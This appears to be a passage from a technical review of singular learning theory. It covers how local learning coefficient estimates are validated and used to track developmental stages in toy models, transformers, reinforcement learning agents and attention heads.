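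*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) avoided the problem by replacing the correct answers at each checkpoint with the network's own outputs. This made the network's loss zero, so the checkpoint became a global minimum. The estimate then measures how freely the weights can vary without changing what the network computes at that checkpoint. This removes the dependence on the slope of the training loss, but the estimate no longer describes the landscape that SGD is moving through.

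One test of local learning coefficient (LLC) estimation used deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in turn. When such a network starts from very small weights, it learns a linear function of increasing rank, meaning that its output varies along more and more independent directions. Training passes near a saddle point for each rank. The estimated LLC rose each time the loss dropped and the network moved on to the next saddle. Because the changes were also visible in the loss, the experiment was a useful check on the estimator.

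### Tests against known values

Deep linear networks are also the main test of whether the estimates are accurate. The product of several matrices is another matrix, so depth doesn't let these networks compute anything new. But many combinations of matrices have the same product, which makes the loss landscape highly degenerate. In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the lowest LLC among the global minima of such a network. In randomly generated examples, this value falls as the networks get deeper, even though they have more parameters.

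Furman and Lau report results for 545 randomly generated networks, 54 of them with about 100 million parameters. The estimates closely followed Aoyagi's values across all sizes. They remained accurate when Furman and Lau first trained the networks with SGD instead of placing them exactly at a minimum. However, some chains diverged, partly because networks of similar size shared the same step size.

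Furman and Lau also compared SGLD with MALA, which uses the whole dataset at every step. They tested both on a small nonlinear network with two hidden layers of 20 units, using between 100 and 100,000 samples. The two methods gave nearly identical estimates, and SGLD was much faster on the larger datasets. This suggests that using small batches does little harm to the estimates, but the true LLC of this network is unknown, so both methods could share an error.

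In another test, Furman and Lau rescaled the weights of two neighbouring layers by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude without changing the network's function. The estimated LLC stayed the same, as the true LLC does. To get this result, they had to adjust the step size for each group of weights by hand, using their knowledge of the rescaling. In ordinary use, the sampler would have to learn these adjustments.

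Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest LLC among the global minima, but Furman and Lau compared it with estimates at randomly chosen minima, where the true value could be higher. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) used newer mathematical results to calculate the exact LLC at each point they tested, which let them compare highly degenerate minima with more typical ones. Because the calculation requires a lot of computation, they tested the typical minima only in networks of up to about 10,000 parameters, but they tested the most degenerate minima in networks of up to about 100 million.

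In a comparison of SGLD with four other samplers, every sampler gave estimates that were correct on average at some step size, but many SGLD chains diverged at the step sizes where its estimates were correct. SGLD was accurate at typical minima, but its estimates were consistently too low at the most degenerate ones. This bias matters for tracking development because a network can move between more and less degenerate regions during training, and the bias would then change along the curve of estimates.

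Two of the other samplers adapt the step size for each parameter, as many modern training methods do. They worked over a wider range of step sizes and varied less from run to run, but they overestimated the LLC at typical minima. Hitchcock and Hoogland found that the adaptive samplers also ranked pairs of networks by complexity correctly more often. Correct ranking matters more than absolute accuracy when researchers look for changes over training.

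Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSPropSGLD, one of the adaptive samplers, partly because its failures are obvious. When the step size is too large, its estimates become impossibly high or the calculation breaks down. Plain SGLD can return wrong values that look plausible. In a four-layer language model, where they had no true values for comparison, RMSPropSGLD gave a consistent curve over training, but plain SGLD did not.

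These tests don't cover every kind of degeneracy. In a deep linear network, the LLC is always half the codimension (the number of independent directions that lead away from the set of best settings). In general, half the codimension is only an upper limit on the LLC. For the loss w⁴, half the codimension is 1/2, but the LLC is 1/4. Nonlinear networks may contain this kind of degeneracy, and tests on deep linear networks can't show how well the estimator handles it.

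There is also no proof that the sampler should work as well as it does. Existing guarantees for SGLD generally assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows with distance. In a deep linear network with N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so with two or more layers the gradient grows too fast for these guarantees to apply. Related results show that the full-gradient version of the sampler can diverge under such conditions. Hitchcock and Hoogland regard the success of short, local runs as unexplained. Watanabe's theorem doesn't provide the missing proof either, because it assumes a strictly bounded region, while the practical method uses only a spring-like pull toward the starting point.

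All of these tests come from the researchers who developed the estimator and their close collaborators.

### Evidence from larger networks

Researchers don't know the true LLC of any deep nonlinear network, so they have to test estimates for these networks indirectly. One approach is to change the training procedure in ways that should favour simpler solutions. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18 on small images with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum, which carries part of each training step over into the next. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum led to lower LLC estimates and better accuracy on test images. The training loss reached zero in most runs, so it couldn't reveal these differences.

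An experiment with the digit classifier compared ordinary SGD with entropy-SGD, which is designed to find regions of low free energy. Over 80 repetitions, entropy-SGD reached solutions with lower estimated LLCs, as expected from the theory. The estimates for both methods were around 1,000, about 0.1% of the value for a regular model with the same number of parameters. The difference between the methods is more informative than this percentage, because a strong pull toward the trained weights and short sampling chains can both make the estimates too low.

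Researchers can test LLC estimates without knowing the true LLC by compressing the network's weights. A solution with a lower LLC needs fewer additional bits for each halving of the error, so its weights should tolerate coarser rounding.

In *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), Urdshals and colleagues extended the minimum description length principle, which measures complexity by the length of the shortest description, to singular models. They compressed models from Pythia, a family of public language models, by storing weights less precisely, among other methods. The LLC estimates correlated closely, and in some cases linearly, with how far the models could be compressed. This is evidence that the estimates track a real property of language models. But the correlation would be the same if every estimate were too low by the same factor, so it doesn't show that the absolute values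 are right.

Estimating a whole curve takes a lot of computation, because every checkpoint needs its own chains and each sampling step takes about as much computation as a training step with the same batch size. In the ResNet18 experiments on learning rates, Lau and colleagues trained for 30,000 steps with batches of 512 images. Each estimate, made every 1,000 training steps, used 3,000 sampling steps with batches of 2,048 images, so the sampler processed about 12 times as many images as training did. All the ResNet18 experiments together took 287 hours on a single graphics processor. Larger models need more computation per step, and they also tend to need smaller step sizes and therefore longer chains.

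Timaeus says it has estimated LLCs in models with billions of parameters. Researchers can check whether estimates at that size are stable and match other measurements, but the largest networks used to test estimates against exact values had about 100 million parameters and were all linear.

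## Tests in systems where the competing solutions are known

The free energy formula can only compare solutions already identified, and nobody can list the candidates for a language model. Researchers have therefore tested the trade-off between accuracy and complexity in small systems where they can describe the competing solutions, find the loss and LLC of each, and see which one a network uses at each point in training.

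Some of these tests could have contradicted the theory more easily than others. One compares a calculated number with an experimental result. In most of the others, researchers already knew the order in which the solutions appear and checked whether the losses and LLCs fit that order.

### Polygons in the toy model of superposition

In the version of the toy model of superposition that Chen and colleagues mainly studied, the network compresses six features into two dimensions and computes

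f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. The matrix W has two rows and six columns, so each feature i has a column Wᵢ, an arrow in the plane. Each feature also has a bias bᵢ, for 18 parameters in total. Each input has exactly one active feature, with a strength μ between 0 and 1, and the other five are zero. The loss is the squared difference between input and output, summed over the six features and averaged over all inputs.

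When feature i is active, output j is ReLU(μ Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ). Output i should equal μ and the other five outputs should be zero. If two arrows are less than 90° apart, their dot product is positive, and activating one feature tends to switch on the other's output. At 90° or more, this interference does not occur as long as the biases are not positive. Four arrows can fit in the plane with neighboring arrows 90° apart, so a square with arrows of length 1 and biases of zero reconstructs four features perfectly but fails to reconstruct the other two.

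In a pentagon, neighbouring arrows are only 72° apart. Biases of −0.28 block the weaker interference, and the arrows are longer, at 1.17, to offset what the biases subtract from the correct output. A feature still leaks into its neighbours when its strength exceeds about two-thirds. A hexagon, with arrows of length 1.32 and biases of −0.62, encodes all six features, but each less exactly than a pentagon encodes its five.

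Symmetry explains why these shapes are critical points of the loss. Each arrow in a regular polygon has neighbours at equal angles on either side, and their effects on its direction cancel, so the gradient does not turn it. All the arrows share the same length and bias, and Chen and colleagues proved that one pair of values for these makes the rest of the gradient zero. In the pentagon, the sixth arrow has length zero and a negative bias, so its output is zero, and small changes to it have no effect. Chen and colleagues found 18 families of critical points for six features, counting variants that differ in their biases, but they do not claim that the list is complete.

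The losses of the simpler arrangements are easy to calculate. A feature is active in one input out of six, and the average of μ² is 1/3, so a feature whose output is always zero adds 1/18, or about 0.056, to the loss. A bias of 1/12, the feature's average value, holds the output at that value and reduces this to about 0.049. A square with one such constant output and one output that is always zero therefore has a loss of about 0.104.

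Counting also gives the LLCs of the pentagon and hexagon, because here the LLC is half the number of independent directions in which the loss rises. Rotating the whole hexagon doesn't change the loss, which leaves 17 of the 18 directions and an LLC of 8.5. In the pentagon, the sixth arrow's two coordinates and its bias can also vary freely, which leaves 14 directions and an LLC of 7.

| Arrangement | Features encoded | Loss | LLC |
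|---|---|---|---|
| Square with one arm switched off, two constant outputs | 3 | 0.153 | below 5 (estimated) |
| Square, one constant output | 4 | 0.104 | about 5 (estimated) |
| Pentagon | 5 | 0.069 | 7 |
| Pentagon, one constant output | 5 | 0.062 | 8.5 |
| Hexagon | 6 | 0.048 | 8.5 |

### A calculated crossing

The posterior should favour the pentagon when there are few samples and switch to the hexagon as samples increase, because the hexagon's loss is lower by 0.0206 but its LLC is higher by 1.5. Based on these two differences alone, the switch should happen at about 445 samples. But the hexagon has larger weights, and the prior, a bell curve centred on zero, gives large weights less probability. Chen and colleagues estimated that this adds 2.75 to the hexagon's free energy relative to the pentagon's, which moves the switch to 601 samples.

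They then sampled from the actual posterior with a Markov chain method, using ten datasets at each sample size. They classified each draw by the number of corners its arrows formed and the number of positive biases. Hexagons became more common than pentagons at a sample size between 600 and 700.

This is the most demanding test of the theory in any of these systems, because nothing in the calculation was fitted to the draws. But the calculation assumes that most of the constant terms in the free energy come from the prior, and these terms account for about a quarter of the predicted sample size. The classification became unreliable below about 400 samples, so agreement in that range is weak evidence for the theory.

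### The same polygons under SGD

The posterior in that experiment involves no training. To see what SGD does, Chen and colleagues trained the network on 1,000 samples. They started close to a square so that runs would pass through high-loss critical points early.

In one run, the loss settled on three plateaus in turn. It was about 0.153 while the network encoded three features, and dropped to about 0.104 when the network encoded a fourth. It dropped again, to about 0.069, when the network encoded a fifth and the arrows representing the features went from forming a square to forming a pentagon. The estimated local learning coefficient rose at both drops. Chen and colleagues report that it rose from about 5 to 7 at the second.

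Fewer than a third of the runs from 30 random seeds made any transition, but in every transition the loss fell and the estimated LLC rose. Another 400 runs started from draws from the posterior at a sample size of 100, and their losses again plateaued at the values of the catalogued critical points. The LLC estimates for the most degenerate arrangements were negative, so the ranking of the estimates is more reliable than their values.

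Chen and colleagues proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis after seeing this pattern, so the runs can't independently test it. They checked each observed transition by comparing the free energies of the two arrangements, and most had a matching Bayesian transition. Two cases were unclear because the free energies would cross at sample sizes so small that the constant terms dominate.

Even where a match exists, it can be weak. Some runs went from the pentagon to a version of it with one constant output. The free energy formula puts that crossing at about 1,600 samples, by which point the posterior has long favoured the hexagon. It already does so at 1,000 samples, yet Chen and colleagues never saw SGD go from the pentagon to the hexagon. The trade-off gave the right direction for every move SGD made, but the posterior would have been a poor predictor of where the runs ended.

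### Why a general solution can appear and then fade

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied the trade-off in transformers with 2.65 million parameters. They gave each network sequences of 16 pairs (x, y), where x is a list of eight random numbers and y is a weighted sum of them plus noise. The eight weights, called the task, stay the same throughout a sequence, but the network never sees them and must predict each y from the pairs before it. Each training sequence uses one task from a fixed set of M, which the researchers picked at random beforehand.

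There are two well-understood ways to do this. Ridge regression finds the weights that best fit the earlier pairs, with a penalty on large weights, and it works for any task. The memorising solution stores the M training tasks and takes a weighted average of them. The weight of each task is proportional to

exp(−S/(2σ²))

where S is the sum of the task's squared errors on the earlier pairs and σ² is the variance of the noise, here 0.125.

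For example, suppose that each task has one weight instead of eight, and that the two training tasks have weights 1 and −1. If the first pair is x = 1, y = 0.5, ridge regression estimates the weight as 0.5/1.125, or about 0.44. The memorising solution gives almost exactly 1, because the task with weight 1 fits the pair far better than the other does. This estimate is better than ridge regression's if the sequence comes from a training task, but badly wrong if it comes from a new task with a weight of 0.4.

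The memorising solution has the lowest possible loss on the training tasks for any finite number of tasks M. Its advantage over ridge regression shrinks as M grows, because a larger random set of tasks more closely resembles the distribution it came from.

Earlier work had established most of the behaviour to be explained. In 2023, Raventós and colleagues showed that fully trained transformers end up close to the memorising solution when M is small and close to ridge regression when M is large. In 2024, Panwar and colleagues found that at intermediate M, transformers first approach ridge regression and then move away from it towards the memorising solution. A preference for accuracy explains why they end up memorising but not why they first approach ridge regression, which is less accurate, while a preference for simplicity explains only why ridge regression comes first.

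Carroll and colleagues combined the two. In their account, the balance shifts from simplicity towards accuracy as training goes on, in the same way that it shifts in the free energy formula as samples accumulate. The outcome then depends on how the memorising solution compares with ridge regression at each M:

| Number of tasks | Memorising solution compared with ridge | Expected training | Values of M where this happened |
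|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Much lower loss, lower LLC | Straight to memorising | 1 to 4 |
| Intermediate | Lower loss, higher LLC | Ridge first, then memorising | 16 to 128 |
| Large | Slightly lower loss, much higher LLC | Ridge until the end of the run | 362 and above |

Between these ranges, the networks' behaviour changed gradually with the number of tasks. With 6 or 8 tasks, they moved partway towards ridge regression and then away from it. With 182 or 256, they ended between the two solutions.

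To track the detour, Carroll and colleagues tested every checkpoint on new tasks, where ridge regression does well and memorising does badly. With 64 training tasks, the loss on new tasks fell until step 9,200 of 150,000, then rose as the network specialised. The turning point came later with more tasks, moving from about step 2,600 with 16 tasks to step 14,700 with 128. The crossing condition would suggest this order, since a smaller advantage in loss and a larger difference in LLC both delay a crossing, but it does not give the step numbers.

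The detour also appeared on the training tasks. Carroll and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to compare the outputs of all checkpoints on the same 512 sequences. These sequences came from a task that every training set included. With more training tasks, the paths bent further towards the outputs of ridge regression before turning away. The two main directions captured only 27.5% of the variation, and plots of this kind can contain bends even when the movement is random. Carroll and colleagues trust the bend because it coincides with the turning point in the loss on new tasks.

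### What the complexity estimates add

Carroll and colleagues knew about the detour before they explained it, so its existence is not a successful prediction. However, their explanation also implies that the LLC of the memorising solution should increase with M and overtake the LLC of ridge regression at about the number of tasks where the detour begins. They could check this separately.

The estimates mostly agree with the predictions. Carroll and colleagues measured networks at the end of training, using those trained on few tasks to represent the memorising solution and the one trained on unlimited tasks to represent ridge regression. The LLC of the memorising networks rose with the number of tasks, M, and passed that of the ridge network as the detour began to appear. Their explanation would have failed if the memorising networks' LLC had stayed lower at every M.

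However, the estimate stopped rising above 32 tasks. Carroll and colleagues had expected it to keep increasing, and they suggest that the networks may have learned the memorising solution only incompletely. The turning point kept moving later between 32 and 128 tasks, so if these estimates are right, the shrinking advantage in loss would have to account for most of the delay. The estimates for networks with few tasks could be slightly too low, because the sampler had not fully settled by the end of its run.

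Carroll and colleagues' explanation concerns a ridge solution that the network passes through on its way to memorising, but they measured the LLC in a separate network that stayed at the ridge solution. They therefore had to assume that the LLC is the same in both cases.

LLC estimates taken over the course of training could help close this gap, but the results were mixed. With the smaller intermediate numbers of tasks, the LLC jumped around when the network moved away from the ridge regression solution, as the explanation requires. With the larger intermediate numbers, there was little or no jump. The turning point in these runs came close to a decline in the LLC that occurred with any number of tasks, and this decline may have hidden the change.

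The clearest conflict with the Bayesian account is at large M. Since the memorising solution always has a slightly lower loss, the posterior must eventually favour it, however many tasks there are. The transformers with 362 or more tasks never left ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues considered several reasons:

- The network may be too small to store so many tasks accurately. Smaller networks did stop memorising at slightly lower numbers of tasks.
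- Training may have been too short. But with 256 tasks the turning point came before step 30,000, so time was not obviously running out.
- The network may lose its ability to reorganise after an early period of training.
- SGD may simply differ from Bayesian learning here.

They did not settle on any of these. They describe the match between the transformers and the theory as qualitative, and they say the exact rule that governs SGD is still unknown.

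The explanation also leaves out grokking, an important case in which complexity falls. The network first memorises its training examples and much later switches to a general solution with equal loss and lower complexity. Because it doesn't trade complexity for accuracy, the main terms of the formula can't produce a crossing. Carroll and colleagues say that the formula's smaller terms could allow one.

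### Sorting lists: when loss and complexity fall together

In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) found a transition that fits the trade-off less well. They trained a one-layer transformer with two attention heads to sort ten different numbers between 0 and 50. To write the next number in the sorted list, a head attends to the smallest number in the original list that is larger than the current one, and copies it.

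During the first hundred or so steps, the loss fell steeply and the LLC rose. Both then stayed roughly level for a while, with the two heads copying overlapping ranges of numbers. After that, each head came to handle its own separate ranges, and the loss fell again, this time along with the LLC.

Urdshals and Urdshals removed weight decay, a common training rule that shrinks the weights and could have caused these changes. The heads still divided the numbers and the LLC still fell, although the pattern was noisier. They take this as support for the idea that networks naturally prefer simpler solutions.

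That may be right, but the trade-off can't explain why the overlapping arrangement came first, since the divided one has both a lower loss and a lower LLC. Unless the smaller terms of the free energy account for the order, the explanation must be the path SGD took. The slope of the loss is unlikely to have caused the fall in the LLC estimates, because a slope that flattens as training converges makes the estimate rise. However, the estimate also fell slightly in a network with only one head, which couldn't divide the work, so part of the fall may have another cause.

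The training data also affected the outcome. When the numbers in each list were closer together, the network first divided them between its two heads, but later one head copied all of them and the other partly counteracted it. The LLC fell further.

Urdshals and Urdshals described these solutions after examining the trained networks, and set the boundaries between stages partly by eye. If they had used only the peaks and troughs of their measurements, as some other researchers do, the overlapping stage would not have counted as a stage. The study is therefore exploratory, but it gives an example of the kind of transition that counts against the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis.

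### Reinforcement learning: regret in place of loss

In reinforcement learning, a network learns from rewards for its actions and has no correct answers to copy. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the theory to this case. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and its regret is the difference between the best achievable average reward and its own:

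G(w) = R_max − R(w)

Regret replaces the loss. An episode, one complete attempt at the task, replaces the training sample. After n episodes, the learner's distribution over parameters is

p(w) ∝ exp(−n Gₙ(w)) φ(w)

where φ is the prior and Gₙ estimates the regret from the episodes so far. Different versions of the network may have produced those episodes, so the estimate gives more weight to the ones that the policy w would have been more likely to produce.

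With these substitutions, Elliott and colleagues proved a free energy formula of the same form as Watanabe's, in which a region's free energy is about nG + λ log n. The posterior can therefore favor a simple policy with high regret at first, then shift to a complex policy with low regret as n grows.

The proof requires that no episode can earn more than the best average reward achievable from its starting position. This holds if actions have fixed results and the network can represent a perfect policy. The revised paper corrects an error that Edmund Lau found in the original statement of this assumption. For policies that are only locally optimal, the formula also needs a limit on random variation, which researchers have to verify case by case. The policies at intermediate plateaus are not globally optimal, so this condition applies to the transitions of interest.

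Elliott and colleagues derived two predictions for training with SGD. The regret should fall in sudden drops between plateaus, and the LLC should rise at each drop. Other researchers had already seen plateaus in reinforcement learning, so the LLC prediction is more informative.

For their test, Elliott and colleagues trained a network to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on an open 11-by-11 grid. The reward for reaching the cheese shrinks with every step. In some episodes the cheese is in the top-left corner, and in the rest it can be anywhere. There are only 14,520 combinations of mouse and cheese positions, so the researchers could calculate the regret exactly.

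The network typically went through three policies:

1. **Drifting.** The mouse moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is.
2. **Heading for the corner.** The mouse takes a shortest path to the top-left corner and passes through the cheese if it lies on the way.
3. **Heading for the cheese.** The mouse takes a shortest path to the cheese, wherever it is.

Each time the policy changed, the regret quickly dropped and the estimated LLC quickly rose. Over 25 runs, the average estimate was about 28 (standard deviation about 6) for drifting, 126 (about 47) for heading to the corner and 329 (about 85) for heading to the cheese. The averages are well separated even though individual runs varied a good deal.

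This result supports the theory's prediction about the LLC, which the experiment could have contradicted. Elliott and colleagues chose the settings for these 25 runs to maximize the number with two transitions. That choice makes the three-policy sequence look more regular than it is, but it would not obviously make the LLC rise instead of fall. With some other settings, the network skipped the corner policy and went directly from drifting to heading for the cheese, which the theory allows.

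The size of the increases is less certain than the fact that they occurred. Elliott and colleagues used a fairly stiff spring in the sampler, with strength 200 against an nβ of 1,000. At these settings, a direction with a curvature of 1 contributes about 0.42 to the estimate, while one with a curvature of 0.1 contributes about 0.17. Some of the rise could therefore come from existing directions becoming steeper.

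In every run, the estimated LLC also fell gradually during the final stage, while the policy and its regret hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues think SGD was moving towards simpler ways of representing the same policy. Such a move lowers the free energy, but the two predictions do not cover it because they concern only the transitions.

A larger difference in regret should make a crossing come earlier, so researchers can compare whether transitions come earlier or later as the task changes. The theory doesn't predict when in training a transition should happen, because the calculated crossing depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling all the rewards would leave the best policy unchanged but double the differences in regret, which would move the calculated crossing to a smaller number of episodes.

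The results on this point are mixed. Elliott and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the number of training steps before the network went from drifting to heading for the corner. The transition came sooner when the reward shrank faster with each step, as expected, since wasted moves then lose more reward. But it came later when the cheese was more often away from the corner, even though they argue that this gives the network a stronger incentive to stop drifting. The crossing condition implies an earlier transition in that case, unless the LLCs of the two policies also change with the position of the cheese.

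## Tracing development to attention heads and kinds of data

An LLC curve for a whole network shows when the loss landscape around the parameters changes, but not which part of the network changed or which patterns in the data were involved. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues used the curve to divide the training of a two-layer language model into five stages, but they needed other measurements to find that the model learned common pairs of tokens in one stage and formed induction heads in another. Researchers have since used the same theory to develop tools that measure one attention head or one kind of text at a time.

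### Refined learning coefficients

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) refines the LLC in two ways. The weight-refined LLC measures one component, such as an attention head, by varying only that component's weights. The data-refined LLC uses the loss on a particular kind of data, such as computer code, instead of the loss on the whole training distribution. Researchers can also combine the two.

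Let v stand for the component's weights and u for all the others, with the checkpoint at (u*, v*). V(ε) is now the volume of nearby settings v whose loss on the chosen data, with u held at u*, differs from the checkpoint's loss by less than ε. The refined LLC is

λ = −lim log₂ [V(ε/2) / V(ε)] as ε approaches 0

This is again the exponent in the volume law, since halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ. To estimate it, researchers run the usual sampler but vary only the component's weights and draw batches from the chosen data.

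A component's refined LLC also depends on the rest of the network. In the earlier example of a network that computes w₁w₂x, the loss is proportional to w₁²w₂². If w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, varying w₁ alone gives a loss proportional to w₁² and a refined LLC of 1/2. If both weights are zero, varying w₁ alone doesn't change the loss, so its refined LLC is 0. The refined LLCs of the parts don't have to add up to the LLC of the whole. When both weights are zero, each has a refined LLC of 0, but the pair has an LLC of 1/2.

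The estimates have the same weaknesses as those for whole networks. Data refinement adds another, because a network trained on many kinds of text is usually not at a minimum of the loss for code alone. The term that keeps samples near the trained weights was also strong (γ = 300, with nβ = 30), so a direction with a curvature of 1 contributes about 0.05 to the estimate instead of 0.5. Wang and colleagues do not claim that the absolute values are accurate, but they expect the ranking to be right.

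### How the heads become different

The two-layer language model has about 3 million parameters and eight attention heads in each layer, without the other processing layers that transformers usually contain. It trained for 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, a public collection of web pages, code, scientific papers, legal opinions and other text. The label 1:6 means head 6 in layer 1, counting both from 0.

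Wang and colleagues sorted the heads into types by what they attend to and what goes wrong when a head is ablated, meaning switched off or replaced by its average output:

| Type | Heads | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 0:1, 0:4 | Attend to the token just before |
| Current-token | 0:5 | Attends to the current token |
| Induction | 1:6, 1:7 | Predict what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token |
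| Multigram | The other eleven | Help predict common sequences of tokens |

A multigram is a sequence that occurs often in the data, here usually three or four tokens long and sometimes with gaps.

The weight-refined LLC curves of the heads looked alike at the start of training, then diverged, with heads of the same type ending up with curves of similar height and shape. A standard clustering algorithm, given only the curves, sorted the heads in each layer into groups that matched the types. In layer 1, the heads with the highest refined LLCs had memorised the most multigrams, while those with lower values followed simpler rules, such as induction or matching brackets.

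The match is informative because the types came from the heads' behaviour, not from the curves. But Wang and colleagues had to choose the number of clusters, and "multigram head" is a label for every head that did not fit another type.

### Code and natural language

Wang and colleagues also refined the LLC by data, which let them predict what individual heads specialise in. They expected induction heads to matter more for code, which repeats variable names and syntax, and multigram heads to matter less, because many of the multigrams in ordinary prose are rare in code. As predicted, the refined LLCs of the induction heads were higher on code than on the Pile as a whole, and those of the layer-1 multigram heads were lower.

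The two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, had almost the same refined LLC on the Pile at the end of training, but on code the value for 1:6 was clearly higher. This suggested that 1:6 had specialised in patterns common in code. To check, Wang and colleagues ablated each head and looked at the tokens whose loss rose most. For 1:6 these tended to involve punctuation and special characters, while for 1:7 they came more from natural language. Ablation is a different method from the refined LLC, but the check relied on the researchers' reading of selected examples.

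### The multigram circuit

Until about the third of the five training stages, when the previous-token heads begin to form, the two-layer model behaves much like a one-layer model. Wang and colleagues suspected that heads in different layers then start to work together on complex multigrams, which displaces some of what the heads had learned about simple ones. They tested this by measuring data-refined LLCs on text generated by a one-layer transformer, which can only produce patterns that a one-layer model can learn.

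Early in training, the heads' values on this text were close to their values on the Pile. From about the third stage, they fell below their values on the Pile, and the relative drop was smallest for the multigram heads in layer 1. The drop was easy to explain for the previous-token, current-token and induction heads, which helped with simple multigrams at first and later served other functions. It was surprising for the multigram heads in layer 0, because ablation showed that they were mainly involved in multigrams throughout training.

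Wang and colleagues proposed that these layer-0 heads forget some simple multigrams and begin to pass information to the multigram heads in layer 1. They tested this in three ways:

1. **Ablation at two points in training.** Head 1:5 helps to predict closing brackets. At the end of training, ablating head 0:7 damaged the same predictions. At step 8,500 it damaged predictions of other multigrams instead.
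2. **Path patching.** This method changes what one component passes to another and leaves the other connections alone. Wang and colleagues replaced the signal from the layer-0 multigram heads only where it entered head 1:5. In made-up sentences with a quotation inside parentheses, the loss on the closing marks went up, starting at the time when they expected the heads to change roles. With simple parentheses, the effect was small by the end of training.
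3. **Composition scores.** These compare the directions in which an earlier head writes to the residual stream with the directions from which a later head reads. During the fourth stage, when the induction heads formed, the scores between multigram heads in the two layers rose together, while those between layer-0 multigram heads and induction heads fell.

Path patching gives causal evidence that head 1:5 comes to depend on the earlier layer for nested brackets. The evidence for a wider circuit that includes all the multigram heads is weaker and consists mostly of the composition scores, which show that heads can communicate but not what they communicate.

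### Susceptibilities

A data-refined LLC needs a separate sampling run for each kind of data, so calculating one for every token in a large sample would be impractical. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang et al., 2025) introduced the susceptibility, which can be calculated for many tokens from the same draws. It measures how a component's response changes when the data distribution shifts slightly. The name comes from physics, where magnetic susceptibility measures how strongly a material responds to a weak magnetic field.

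Suppose that the training data come from a distribution q, and that a small fraction h of the data is replaced with data from another distribution q′:

q_h = (1 − h)q + hq′

For a component C, let φ_C be the increase in the overall loss when only the weights of C move away from the checkpoint. The susceptibility is the rate at which the average of φ_C changes as h increases from zero, divided by nβ:

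χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ_C⟩/dh

The angle brackets stand for an average over the local posterior, the distribution around the checkpoint that the sampler draws from. This distribution gives each setting a weight proportional to exp(−nβL), apart from the spring. Shifting the data changes L by h(L′ − L), where L′ is the loss on the new data, so it multiplies each weight by exp(−nβh(L′ − L)). Settings where the new data have a relatively high loss become less likely. If these are also the settings where φ_C is high, the average of φ_C falls. Working out the derivative gives

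χ = −Cov[φ_C, L′ − L]

The covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise and fall together. Computing it requires only the original distribution, so researchers don't need to retrain the network on new data or sample again for each shift.

For a single token y after a context x, the loss ℓ = −log p(y | x, w) takes the place of L′:

χ = −Cov[φ_C, ℓ − L]

Up to constant factors, the susceptibility is approximately the rate at which the component's refined LLC changes as the data shift, assuming the checkpoint remains a minimum for the shifted data.

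Baker and colleagues interpret a negative susceptibility to mean that changes to the head that increase the overall loss also tend to make y less likely. They call this *expression*, because the head seems to support the prediction of y. When the susceptibility is positive, changes that increase the overall loss tend to make y more likely, as if the head normally made y less likely, and they call this *suppression*.

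### An example with two heads

Suppose that a text consists half of repeated phrases and half of word endings. The sampler produces two equally likely draws for each of two heads, one that leaves the head as it is and one that disturbs it. The disturbance changes the losses like this:

| Disturbed head | Loss on repeats | Loss on endings | Overall loss | χ for repeats | χ for endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
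| A | +0.6 | +0.2 | +0.4 | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| B | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.2 | +0.03 | −0.03 |

For head A, the disturbance raises the overall loss by 0.4 and the loss on repeats by 0.2 more than that. With two equally likely draws, the covariance is the product of these two differences divided by 4, or 0.4 × 0.2 / 4 = 0.02. The susceptibility is therefore −0.02, and head A expresses repeats.

Head B has a positive susceptibility for repeats because the disturbance made them easier to predict, which fits the idea that the head suppresses repeats. Head A also has a positive susceptibility for endings, even though the disturbance made them harder to predict. The formula compares each token with the average, so a positive value can also mean that a head helps with a token, but less than with others.

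Each pattern now has a list of responses, one per head: (−0.02, +0.03) for repeats and (+0.02, −0.03) for endings. In a real network, researchers calculate such a list, called a susceptibility vector, for many thousands of tokens. They then look for tokens with similar vectors and for heads that respond together.

### Recovering the induction circuit

Baker and colleagues applied the method to the two-layer language model at the end of training. They took 20,000 tokens from each of the datasets, which included code, emails and scientific papers, and ran a separate principal component analysis for each layer.

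The first component accounted for about 95% of the variation in layer 0 and 99% in layer 1. All heads contributed to it about equally. Their susceptibilities were mostly positive for word endings, repeated patterns and closing brackets, and negative for spaces and the beginnings of words. Baker and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned to divide text into words.

Part of this component may come from how they calculate susceptibilities. They vary only one head's weights to find φ_C, but they average ℓ − L over draws in which all the weights vary. This mismatch adds a positive amount for every token whose loss rises more than average when the whole network is disturbed. Apart from its scale, the added amount is much the same for every head, so it could produce a shared component even if no head suppresses anything.

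The second component accounted for only 1.8% of the variation in layer 0 and 0.4% in layer 1, but it was easier to connect with a known mechanism. It separated the previous-token, current-token and induction heads from all the others. Among the tokens, it separated repeated patterns from word endings. Heads in the induction circuit tended to express repeats, while the others tended to suppress them. A third component was partly related to bracket matching, but less clearly.

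Baker and colleagues examined four training runs, each with a different random start. The second component picked out the induction circuit in all four, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of one run. But they already knew which heads belonged to the circuit, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a known structure. Someone without that knowledge would have had less reason to pay attention to a component that accounts for such a small share of the variation.

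A head's susceptibility for a token also depends on the token's context. In scientific papers, head 0:0 had positive values for "to" in ordinary sentences and negative values when "to" was part of a command for typesetting mathematics. Head 1:7 had a positive value for a slash in a web address and a negative value for a slash between two alternatives.

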